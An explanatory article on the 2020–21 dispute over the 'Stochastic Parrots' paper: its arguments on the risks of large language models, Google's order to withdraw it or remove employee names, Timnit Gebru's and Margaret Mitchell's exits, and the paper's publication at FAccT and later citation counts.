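# Did Google suppress the "Stochastic Parrots" paper?

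## The claim, the short answer and what the paper says

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes the risks of large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. While they were drafting the paper, Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell led an ethics research group at Google. Gebru's job there ended in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. A common account of the dispute gives the impression that Google suppressed the paper and it never appeared.

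"Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 at the conference it had been submitted to, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), under a license that lets anyone read it for free. Google had ordered its employees in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed. Several Google employees who worked on the paper are not listed as authors.

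The mistaken impression is easy to explain, because it matched what the public could see for about three months. Journalists were describing a paper that their readers could not read, partly because the authors did not want such an early version to circulate. Bender gave MIT Technology Review a draft for its December 2020 article, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, on condition that the magazine not publish the draft. WIRED, which also saw the draft that month, compared the way it passed among AI researchers to samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union.

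### The people and the stages of publication

Gebru was already well known in 2020. Her 2018 study of facial recognition software found that it misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35 percent of the time and made almost no mistakes with white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black AI researchers. She and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Bender was a tenured professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington.

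Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the collaboration began when Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything on the ethical questions that the new language models raised. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of the Google team.

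University researchers can usually submit a paper to a conference without asking anyone, but a company such as Google first reviews the paper internally and decides whether it may be submitted. The authors then submit it by the conference's deadline, and the organizers send it to outside researchers for peer review. If those reviewers recommend it and the conference accepts it, the authors revise the text and submit a final version, which the conference publishes in its proceedings. In computer science this counts as full publication, much as a journal article does in other fields.

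Google's review and FAccT's are independent. Bender pointed out to MIT Technology Review that FAccT would do its own substantial review of the paper, whatever Google had concluded.

The word "retract" is misleading here because the paper had been submitted to a conference but not yet published when Google stepped in in November 2020. A journal or conference retracts a paper after publishing it, usually because of serious error or misconduct. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits of having a seat at the table* and WIRED both used "retract" for what Google had asked of Gebru. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, used "withdraw", the exact term for pulling a submission before it appears. Anyone who takes "retract" in its scholarly sense will think that the paper was published and then removed, or that somebody had found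 it unsound. Google's order to withdraw the submission or take the names off it implies neither.

### Cost and carbon

The published text makes the same four-part case that MIT Technology Review found in the draft, in places word for word. Its table of recent language models begins in 2019 with entries including Google's BERT, which had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The last entry, Google's Switch-C from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text. Bender and colleagues asked what the downsides of that growth were and whether anyone had thought enough about them before going further.

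For the environmental cost they relied on Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, who trained several models for up to a day each to see how much power the hardware drew. They then scaled the result up to the full training times that the models' developers had reported:

energy in kilowatt-hours = 1.58 × *t* × (*p*<sub>c</sub> + *p*<sub>r</sub> + *g* × *p*<sub>g</sub>) / 1000

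Here *t* is the training time in hours, *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> are the watts that the main processors and the memory draw, and *g* is the number of graphics processors, each drawing *p*<sub>g</sub> watts. The factor 1.58 adds the overhead of an average data center, mostly cooling. Each kilowatt-hour then counts as 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide, the American average.

Two of Strubell and colleagues' results matter for the Stochastic Parrots paper, and they measure different things. The smaller is 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a single training run of the basic version of BERT on 64 graphics processors over 79 hours. The published paper omits that number and gives only their comparison with a flight across the United States. The comparison is loose, since their own table puts one passenger's air travel between New York and San Francisco at 1,984 pounds.

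The larger figure, 626,155 pounds or 284 metric tons, is for a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to improve a translation model. Strubell and colleagues calculated that it would have taken 274,120 hours, or about 31 years, on eight graphics processors. Training one large model of the same family without a search produced an estimated 192 pounds of emissions. The 284 tons therefore come from searching for a design, which doesn't have to be repeated each time someone trains a model. The published paper is slightly inaccurate about this, because it says Strubell and colleagues trained the model with the search, when they had calculated the emissions from other people's reports.

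The estimate was also far too high. In April 2021, a month after the conference, Patterson and colleagues explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the real search had used a smaller model, which reduced the computation in each step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of data, which reduced it by a further factor of 8. It had also run on Google's own chips. *Primer* (2021), a later paper on architecture search, cites their corrected figure as 3.2 tons, almost ninety times less than 284. Bender and colleagues could not have used the correction, which came out after their paper, but their most striking number was wrong.

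Their ethical argument depends on large models doing some environmental harm, but not on that particular figure. They asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan hit by floods, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The financial cost raised a similar problem. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the architecture search took at least $150,000 of computing to gain 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, and few universities can spend that much.

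### Training data and research effort

Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained on a large part of the web has not learned from a fair sample of humanity. They followed the text from its writers to the finished training set. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet. The text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 Pew survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Harassment pushes some groups off the big sites. The makers of one large collection also filtered out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography, but also a good deal of what gay and transgender people write for one another.

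"Stochastic Parrots" argues that the remaining training text over-represents the views of people who already hold power, and that models pick up those views. It cites studies in which BERT linked phrases about disabled people with negative words, and models like GPT-3 produced abusive sentences from harmless prompts. Because a model's training text stays fixed while usage changes, the model can also keep older, less inclusive language in circulation.

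Checking for all this afterwards is hard because an auditor has to know in advance which groups and insults to look for. The authors used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of having a dataset that nobody documented when it was collected and that is now too large to document. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than the budget could cover. That would have severely limited developers who were then racing to gather as much text as possible.

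The third risk concerned researchers' time. BERT had set records on tests meant to measure language understanding, and about 26 percent of the papers the authors sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. Trying to beat such tests with ever larger models took time away from other methods and from languages that lack huge collections of text.

This rests on a stronger claim, that the models doing well on these tests did not understand language at all. The paper gives two grounds for it. First, it cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and so exposed how much the models had relied on them. Second, it uses an argument Bender had made earlier with Alexander Koller, that a language pairs forms with meanings, the training data contain only forms, and so a system that learns from those data has no access to meaning. The experiments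 cover only particular models on particular tests, while the argument from form, if it is right, applies to any model that learns from text alone, however large. What follows relies mainly on that argument.

### The parrot

The phrase in the title belongs to the fourth risk, which is about readers at least as much as machines. People make sense of one another by guessing at what the other person knows and means to convey, and they do it even with a writer they have never met. Faced with fluent text from a model, they do the same, and so they supply a meaning that, on the authors' view, nobody put there. In the paper's definition a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It works from probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." ("Stochastic" means governed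 by chance.)

"Stochastic Parrots" warns of harms that follow from that misplaced trust. Extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathizers to make a recruit feel that others shared his views. Translation software could produce a fluent but wrong sentence. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Throughout the paper, the authors worried that such text enters a conversation without anyone being answerable for whether it is true.

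These claims were about the systems of 2020 and early 2021. By 2026, models write working software and run as agents, with copies of a model supervising other copies. Both Bender and Mitchell returned to the phrase that year, Bender in a post of "frequently unasked questions" and Mitchell in one headed "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot" (Salvaggio, 2026). Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* quotes Bender as replying to "a bunch of misconceptions" about the phrase, and cautions that there is more to Mitchell's piece than its headline.

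### A survey that some readers found dull

The paper's recommendations were mild given its history. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh energy use and cost before starting, choose training text carefully, and imagine in advance how a project might fail. They did not call for a ban on large models. They acknowledged that better language models could improve automatic captions for deaf people, and they wondered whether developers might watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it. They were most critical of software designed to pass as human, which they thought risked extreme harm.

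The paper reported no new experiments. It was a survey, and other researchers had already published much of its evidence. The draft listed 128 references. Simonite reports that Mitchell thought the project worthwhile but expected it to come across as boring, and an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road". In December 2020, WIRED described the draft as strikingly uncontroversial and found no attack on Google in it.

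The subject still concerned Google directly. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and its search engine was by then using BERT. Even so, in a June 2021 post titled *Stochastic parrots*, a writer at the linguistics blog Language Log found the published paper so bland that it was hard to see how approving it could have done Google any real harm.

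## September to December 2020: the review, the order and Gebru's exit

For about two months after Gebru first wrote to Bender, the managers at Google who heard about their paper were friendly to it or said nothing. In that first exchange, in September 2020, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written on the subject, and Bender answered "Sorry, I haven't!", according to messages that CNN saw. That month Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Simonite reports that two other teams working on responsible AI had attended, but nobody had invited Gebru and Mitchell's team, and a product manager had led the discussion of ethics.

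In October Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave Gebru a glowing annual review. He suggested that she work with other teams on making language software "consistent with our AI Principles", the rules Google had adopted for its AI work. She replied that she was drafting a paper with Bender and others. Dean wrote back that the subject was "definitely not my area of expertise" but that he would learn from reading the paper. Gebru also told the communications department about the paper and mentioned it to Marian Croak, an executive on one of Google's internal review panels, who asked for a copy.

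Vice and VentureBeat both drew on a letter by Google employees, but they give different dates for Google's approval of the paper. Vice reports that Gebru submitted it for internal review on October 7 and got approval the next day. VentureBeat reports that her manager, Samy Bengio, and a subject expert first approved it in September, before it entered the company's formal review system. Both could be right if the September approval was preliminary. Either way, someone at Google had approved the paper by the time it went to FAccT, and Dean has never denied that. He complained that the approval came before the reviewers had given their feedback.

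Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had also sought criticism herself from people who had built large language models, people who used them, people who studied their biases, and people likely to disagree with the paper. She still meant to revise the text based on their comments.

### The order

At about 2 p.m. on Thursday, November 19, a meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar for 4:30 that afternoon. Nobody would tell her what it was about. Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research and Bengio's superior, told her there that the paper could not go ahead as it was and gave her until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. Google set the deadline itself, and FAccT did not need the final version for more than another month.

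Google demanded that the authors either withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Simonite reports that Kacholia offered both options at the meeting, but Gebru's descriptions of it mention only withdrawal. The choice was explicit by November 30 at the latest, when Kacholia wrote to ask for confirmation that Gebru had "either retracted the paper or taken the names of the authors out".

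The difference between withdrawing the paper and removing the Google employees' names matters to the question of suppression. Withdrawal would have removed the paper from the conference. Removing the names would have left Bender and her graduate student, neither of whom worked for Google, free to publish every criticism in it, but readers would not have learned that five Google employees had helped write it. In either case, Google insisted that the paper not appear under its employees' names. Dean said something similar in the statement he made public on December 4. SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’* quotes him as writing that gaps in the paper "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it."

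Gebru saw the order as more than a narrow dispute about affiliation. She described it to colleagues as being "blocked from adding your voice to the research community". That was a fair description of both options for an employee who wanted credit for her own research.

### Feedback read aloud

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, it contained no specific edits. The complaints were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems it described. Google later explained the secrecy to Simonite by saying that managers had feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

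Gebru had seen Google's public relations and policy staff tone down research before by objecting to particular words or details, and she thought they might want the same this time. She spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. Because she still did not know who had objected, she called it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She sent it to Kacholia on November 27 with a note saying she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders." Kacholia answered on November 30 by asking whether she had complied. At some point Mitchell also tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's case that it could police itself.

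### The two emails of December 1

Gebru replied to Kacholia by email the next day, setting conditions. The full email has never been published, as Data Center Dynamics noted at the time, so its terms are known only through people who wrote or read it. According to Simonite, Gebru wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and how, and wanted a more transparent process for future papers. Dean described the first condition as a demand for the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, along with their exact feedback. Alabama Public Radio likewise mentions a list of everyone who took part in the decision.

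Simonite gives two versions of what Gebru offered in return. One passage says she would remove herself from the paper, and another says she offered "to kill her own paper". Her own tweets, reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, support the first version. She wrote that if Google met her conditions, "I'll take my name off this paper", and that otherwise "I can work on a last date". Vice and The Next Web also describe an offer to remove her name. Data Center Dynamics reports that she had told Google she would not retract the paper without further discussion. So under her proposal she would have given up credit for the paper without retracting it, although it is unclear what she expected to happen to the names of the other four Google employees.

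Her other email that day went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. Colleagues there were writing a report on how few women the company had hired. Gebru wrote that women made up about 14 percent of her organization's hires that year, compared with 39 percent of Bengio's. She told her colleagues to stop writing such documents, because no leader would face consequences for missing the targets, and to think about pressure from outside the company. As an example of how Google treated people like her, she described its handling of the paper, including the "privileged and confidential" document that she was not allowed to see. In the full text, which Platformer published, she accuses the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

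The next evening Gebru was on a road trip, in Austin, Texas, when one of the people she managed messaged her, "You resigned??" In her personal inbox she found an email from Kacholia turning down her conditions and ending her employment that day. Google had already cut off her work account.

### "Fired" or "resigned"

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. Kacholia wrote to her that the company was "accepting your resignation immediately", in an email that Gebru posted and that Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces. Dean wrote to staff on the morning of December 3 that "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." According to Dean, she had written that she would leave and work on an end date if Google did not meet her demands, which it did not.

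Gebru said she had only opened a negotiation. "I hadn't resigned," she tweeted, adding that she had asked for "simple conditions first" and would respond after her vacation. In another tweet, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, she wrote that she "was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies". She also said nobody had told her she was fired, which she put down to "legal speak". Two weeks later she told NPR (2020): "they're saying I resigned, but I obviously didn't."

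Other people's accounts mostly support Gebru's claim that she did not resign. Mitchell, who had received a copy of the email to Kacholia, tweeted that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation" in it, and Gebru's team began to joke that Google had "resignated" her. Bengio, her direct manager, did not know of any resignation, according to Vice. But NDTV, which carried a Bloomberg interview with Gebru, reported that she had said she would resign after a transition period. That may be the reporter's paraphrase of "a last date". Without the email, outsiders cannot tell whether she used the word "resign".

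Google and Gebru disagree less about the facts of her exit than about whether to call it a resignation or a firing. Both say that she made a conditional offer to leave on a date still to be settled, and that Google then chose the date without her. Kacholia wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager."

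Vice adds that California law treats a worker as fired if she announces a resignation date and her employer dismisses her at once. That rule favors Gebru, though she had offered to agree on a date and had not yet named one. The remaining members of the Ethical AI team condemned the "short-sighted decision to fire and retaliate against" her in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Fortune (2020) reported on December 16. They also asked for Kacholia to be removed from their chain of command.

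### Google's reasons and the replies

Dean's email to staff gave reasons for rejecting the paper, some of them procedural. He wrote that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks for such a review, and had then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a "cross functional team" then reviewed the paper and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication".

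Members of the Ethical AI team replied on December 7 in a public letter issued through Google Walkout for Real Change, which had organized a mass employee protest in 2018. Vice reports that, by their figures, most internal reviews took place right before the deadline and 41 percent took place after it. If those numbers are right, Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule, and a day's notice is very unlikely to be why it ordered this paper withdrawn. The figures don't cover how often Google approved a paper, let the authors submit it and then told them to withdraw it. Dean wrote that the company sometimes judged papers unsuitable for submission, but this one had already been submitted.

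On the content, he objected that the authors had ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and recent work on reducing their biases. The first objection had some merit because the paper's largest carbon figure was far too high, although the correction came out only later. But MIT Technology Review read the draft and found that it cited several efforts to reduce models' size and computing costs and to measure their biases. The authors had argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions for other references.

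Authors can usually fix a gap in the citations within a week. The employees complained in their letter that Google had given them nothing in writing and no chance to revise, although the final version wasn't due for more than a month. The problem was less Google's objections than how it acted on them. Inside Google, Dean repeated his complaint about the energy section so often that some researchers joked it would end up on his tombstone.

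Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, questioned whether Google reviewed papers this way. He tweeted that the company had only checked his own submissions for sensitive information, and "never for the quality of the literature review". He was describing only his own experience, but Dave and Dastin of Reuters also described the standard review as a check for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. They found that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics", which employees dated to June 2020, months before the dispute. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking on subjects such as facial analysis or the categorization of people by race. Dean did not cite that policy, however, and called the review of the Stochastic Parrots paper part of "our regular process".

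### Why Google acted

The order of November 19 and the exit of December 2 were separate decisions and may well have had separate causes. If Dean's account is accurate, ordinary quality control could explain the order. It does not easily explain the confidential document or the lack of any chance to revise, and it does not explain why Gebru had to leave the same day Google rejected her conditions.

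Many of Gebru's supporters thought Google was protecting a valuable technology. The company had begun using BERT on one in ten English searches in late 2019, and about a year later it was using such models on nearly all of them, CNN reports. Vice notes that search had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Kahn points to the cloud business as well, since BERT ran best on Google's own chips, which customers could only rent from Google. Some evidence is more direct. Gebru recalls that Kacholia mentioned product leaders, and one complaint about the paper was that it overlooked how carefully Google had engineered its products. An employee familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads".

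Kahn also gives the best reason to doubt that explanation, or at least to find it unsatisfying. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm, even though GPT-3 was the company's only commercial product, whereas Google had made its fortune before BERT existed. A company could evidently publish criticism of its own model. Kahn guesses that a very large corporation is less willing than a start-up to pay people to criticize its technology in public. The option of removing the names fits that guess rather well, since it would have let the criticism appear as long as it came from somebody else.

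Simonite also heard a theory that other responsible AI groups, which were closer to the product teams, felt that Gebru and her co-authors were intruding on their work. This explanation has the least support. The September meeting that left out Gebru's team shows that the groups were not working closely together, but not that any of them asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and nobody has come forward to say that one did.

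The email to the mailing list, which Kacholia cited in writing, probably helps to explain the speed of what followed, but it cannot have caused the order, which came twelve days earlier. Gebru also had a history of conflict with management. Soon after she arrived in 2018, she criticized the company on the same list, and Dean and a human resources representative called her in to discuss it. Later, after she and a colleague warned Dean about a man accused of harassment, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and the women hired their own lawyers. When Gebru wanted to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of more senior managers, whether she knew that she could "get fired for things". One Google researcher told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm", while others there said that researchers could usually work through managers' objections to a paper.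 Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think "the end result was just about this paper."

Dean told staff in an email that the decision on the paper was one "that Megan and I ultimately made". That leaves open who first objected, whom they consulted and what those people wanted. Gebru suspected vice presidents she did not name, and said she could not imagine Dean starting the process that ended in her firing, only signing off on it. On December 9, Pichai promised an investigation. When it was over, Dean told staff he was sorry that Google had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity". In June 2021, Simonite still found it unclear who had wanted the paper stopped, or why the company had removed Gebru so quickly when she resisted.

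## December 2020 to March 2021: how the paper came out and whose names were missing

The authors never withdrew the paper, so it stayed under review at FAccT while Google and Gebru argued over how she had left. The conference accepted it on December 22, 2020, and the final version was online about a month later. Until then, people could read it only in draft.

### Drafts in circulation

The authors kept the draft private because they hadn't finished it. While FAccT's reviewers had the paper, the authors also sent it to more than 30 people for comments, according to Bender's slides for a talk in September 2022. Gebru evidently expected the paper to come out. She told MIT Technology Review on December 14 that the authors had collected the replies in one document and that she still wanted to address them "before we release this work."

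Reporters got hold of copies anyway. VentureBeat quoted from one in a story that first ran on December 3 and listed all seven authors. The story initially named Emily Denton, a different researcher, instead of Emily Bender, and VentureBeat corrected the mistake the next morning. MIT Technology Review left the Google researchers' names out of its December 4 article because Bender feared repercussions for them, but VentureBeat had already named them.

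Somebody also leaked a complete copy to Reddit. According to Bender's slides, it was the version that had passed Google's internal approval. Pink boxes covered the authors' names, but a commenter in a forum thread about MIT Technology Review's article deleted the boxes in an ordinary drawing program and read what was underneath. Determined readers could therefore find the text before its release, but they couldn't easily check that it was genuine. The New Republic mentioned a document online "purporting to be" the paper but relied on MIT Technology Review's summary.

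Other commentators did the same, sometimes with poor results. That December, Mind Matters' *Google's Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) went through the paper's four risks one by one, though by its own admission it was written "without access to the paper itself". MIT Technology Review had mentioned research on models that "might achieve understanding", and the Mind Matters writer wondered whether Gebru and her colleagues wanted Google to build conscious computers. Their argument about language and meaning was much narrower. Even so, the writer found the paper's concerns "pretty conventional" and thought the paper should be published.

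### Acceptance and release

Bender's slides give the fullest timeline of the paper's publication. The authors submitted it by FAccT's October 7 deadline. The main reviewers finished before the story broke in early December, and Bender notes that this kept the review anonymous. FAccT announced its acceptances on December 22, 20 days after Gebru's exit, with final versions due by January 22.

The anonymity matters because Gebru had co-founded FAccT and both she and Mitchell helped run its 2021 program, according to VentureBeat. Reviewers who don't know whose paper they are reading can't easily favor a friend. The protection was incomplete, because the authors' names had been in the news for almost three weeks when the organizers announced their decision.

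The final text was public by January 23, the day after the deadline. That day the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the paper "is now out" and urged people to read it. On February 1, Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* introduced an interview with Bender by noting that a conference had accepted the paper. VentureBeat was therefore wrong to write around the start of March that FAccT had accepted it "this week", which was actually the week of its official release.

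The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the FAccT conference, published "Stochastic Parrots" on March 1, 2021, on pages 610 to 623 of the proceedings. Bender presented the paper at the conference, which ran online from March 3 to 10. ACM released it under a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone copy, share or adapt the text if they credit the authors, so nobody could have taken it out of circulation after that.

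### Why Google could not stop it

Google could give orders only to its own employees. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, the doctoral student she had brought in, were at the University of Washington, where Bender had tenure. Bender told MIT Technology Review that the affair was "underscoring the value of academic freedom". The university publicized the paper with a news release on March 10.

FAccT decided whether to publish the paper. Google was one of the conference's sponsors, but sponsors do not review papers, and Bender's timeline mentions no attempt by Google to influence the organizers. Google had also allowed for publication, since removing its employees' names was one of the two ways to comply with its order.

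After Google ended Gebru's employment, it could also no longer tell her whether to put her name on the paper. On December 1 she had offered to take her name off if Google met certain conditions. When the paper came out in March, her name was second on the title page, and a note marked her and Bender as joint first authors.

The other Google authors were still bound by the order. In her slides, Bender wrote next to the January deadline, "Still not allowed to include co-authors with Google affiliations". The published paper was therefore close to what Google had demanded as its second option.

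### Seven authors, four names

Seven people wrote the paper, five of whom worked at Google when they submitted it. The printed version has four names at the top.

| Author | Employer in October 2020 | In the printed author list |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | University of Washington | Yes, University of Washington |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Yes, "Black in AI" |
| Angelina McMillan-Major | University of Washington | Yes, University of Washington |
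| Margaret Mitchell | Google | As "Shmargaret Shmitchell", "The Aether" |
| Vinodkumar Prabhakaran | Google | No |
| Mark Díaz | Google | No |
| Ben Hutchinson | Google | No |

Early press reports disagreed about how many authors the paper had. VentureBeat named seven, whereas MIT Technology Review wrote of "six coauthors, four of whom are Google researchers". Most likely, somebody counted Gebru's six co-authors, four of whom (Mitchell, Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson) still worked at Google on December 4, and left out Gebru. MIT Technology Review then treated the six as the whole group. Bender has named the same seven people as VentureBeat in her talks since at least September 2021.

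In the acknowledgments on the last page, Bender and colleagues wrote that the paper was the work of seven authors, but that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". They thanked these colleagues without naming them or Google. In the next paragraph, they thanked 26 people for comments and discussion, including the three missing authors, Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson. The list also includes Samy Bengio, the manager who had read Google's objections aloud to Gebru, and Emma Strubell, whose carbon estimates the paper relies on. Nothing distinguishes the three authors from the other 23 people, so a reader of the printed paper can work out that three authors are missing, but not who they are.

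This was a professional loss for the three, because other researchers cite the names printed on a paper and employers judge researchers partly on their publications. The subject was also close to their earlier work. VentureBeat notes that Díaz had studied age bias in text and that Hutchinson had worked on bias against people with disabilities in language software. Bender has tried to give them back some of the credit by describing the paper in her slides as "joint work" with all of them and by adding "et al" after the four printed names in her own bibliography.

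### "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell's pseudonym barely disguised her name. It adds the mocking "shm-" of "fancy-shmancy" to her first and last names, and Bender confirmed who it was in her 2026 post about the paper, writing "Margaret Mitchell (aka Shmargaret)". "The Aether" may allude to the "Ether" in the title of Gebru's six-page reply to Google, though that could be a coincidence.

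Google still employed Mitchell when the final text was due on January 22, and Goldberg listed the pseudonym "Shmitchell" among the authors a day later. Mitchell was probably looking for a way to stay on the paper without using her real name or Google's. The dates support that explanation but don't prove it. By the time ACM released the paper, she had left Google and no longer needed its permission.

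By that January deadline, Mitchell was already in serious trouble with Google. After Gebru's exit, she had begun to document what had happened and to call on people at Google to apologize and fix their systems, according to Bender's slides. Simonite, citing sources inside Google, reports that Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. On January 20, Google said it had suspended her and that she had set off an internal security system. Google fired her on February 19.

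Google said that a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies. According to the statement quoted by Times Higher Education, these included the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Simonite's sources described the material as Mitchell's own notes. Both accounts could be accurate, since notes on how colleagues behaved might well contain their private data. Google's statement did not identify the documents, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

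The statement did not mention the Stochastic Parrots paper either. Times Higher Education notes that Mitchell had supported Gebru on Twitter and criticized Google's record on diversity until the company fired her. Her dismissal followed from the dispute over Gebru's exit, and there is little sign that the paper's text contributed much to it.

### What changed between draft and final

The authors kept working on the paper after the dispute began. The final version has 158 references, up from 128 in the draft. According to a footnote, the authors looked up one figure on January 21, 2021, the day before the deadline. They also added Google's new Switch-C model to the abstract and the table of models. Goldberg, who had read an earlier draft, called the final version "much improved in many ways".

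Much of the wording stayed the same, including the call for researchers to put energy efficiency first, but some sentences became milder. In the draft that VentureBeat quoted, the authors wrote that most language technology is "in fact built first and foremost" for people who already have the most privilege. In the final version, they dropped that phrase and began the sentence by granting that some language technology "is genuinely designed to benefit marginalized communities". They also narrowed the group they wanted research to center on, from everyone the technology might affect to people it might "adversely" affect.

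Dean had complained that the paper ignored newer work on making models efficient and reducing their biases. The final version does discuss efficiency in some detail. It describes ways to shrink a model, such as training a small one to imitate a large one or storing the model's numbers less precisely, and its table includes DistilBERT, a version of BERT with about a fifth as many parameters. The authors acknowledge that such models sometimes outperform the original, but object that building them still takes a great deal of data and computing. They also cite tools for measuring energy use and advice to run experiments where electricity is cleaner.

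It is less clear how much of this was a response to Google. The draft already cited some work of this kind, so the authors may have expanded an existing discussion. They still concluded that such efforts were insufficient, and they kept the mistaken 284-ton carbon estimate.

Adding Switch-C gave critics a better argument. The authors used it to show how fast models were growing, but Goldberg pointed out that it was more efficient to run than some models with fewer parameters, because it uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to energy use. Goldberg agreed with most of the paper but thought the question in its title was the wrong one, because a small model can also waste energy or learn from bad data. Gebru replied on social media that the authors had also meant the size of the training data. That answers part of the objection,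 since they had argued that people cannot properly document a huge dataset, but it does not help with the carbon argument, where Dean's complaint about efficiency was strongest.

The authors' main remedy for bias was still to choose and document training data carefully. In her 2022 slides, Bender cited a study by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison as partial proof that carefully chosen data could improve an existing model. That study dates from June 2021, so neither Dean nor the authors could have cited it during the dispute.

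### FAccT suspends Google's sponsorship

On February 26, a week after Mitchell's dismissal, program committee member Suresh Venkatasubramanian tweeted that the FAccT conference would pause Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, a Boise State University computer scientist who co-chaired sponsorship for the conference, confirmed the decision to VentureBeat. The executive committee had concluded that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would hinder the conference's strategic plan.

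FAccT had accepted the paper two months earlier, so the suspension did not help get it published. The suspension was also temporary. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education that the conference would revise its sponsorship policy before the next year's event and then consider Google "on equal footing with any other organisation". VentureBeat pointed out that DeepMind, an AI lab in the same corporate group as Google, was also a FAccT sponsor.

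## 2021 to 2026: the paper's reach, Google's later reviews and how the story is told

"Stochastic Parrots" has been cited thousands of times since it came out, though databases give different totals. In April 2026, an index that appears to take its data from OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, listed 4,893 citations. A month later Scinapse, an academic search engine, listed only 3,149. The lower count is the more recent one, so the difference must come from how the two services count citations.

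An undated copy of ACM's web page for "Stochastic Parrots" shows two unlabeled numbers under the authors' names, 493 and 216,683, which are almost certainly citations and downloads. Totals of about 14,000 citations also circulate, probably from Google Scholar.

Each service can count only the citing works that it holds and can match to the paper. ACM relies mostly on formally published work, while Google Scholar also finds theses, unpublished manuscripts and sometimes two versions of the same article on the web, so its totals are usually the highest. This paper may also be harder to match than most because its title ends in a parrot emoji and one of its authors used a pseudonym. Scinapse shows a 1 beside the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and a 22 beside Bender's, so it evidently does not link the pseudonym to Margaret Mitchell's other research. "Several thousand citations by 2026" is a safe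 summary, but an exact figure needs a source and date.

If the ACM numbers are what they seem to be, people had downloaded the paper about 440 times for every citation ACM had found. Some people no doubt downloaded it more than once, but ACM can't count those who read one of the many copies on other websites, which the paper's license allows. The paper has clearly had many readers who don't write research papers. On her web page about the paper, Bender collects translations and translated summaries and links to an audio version.

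### Did the dispute make the paper famous?

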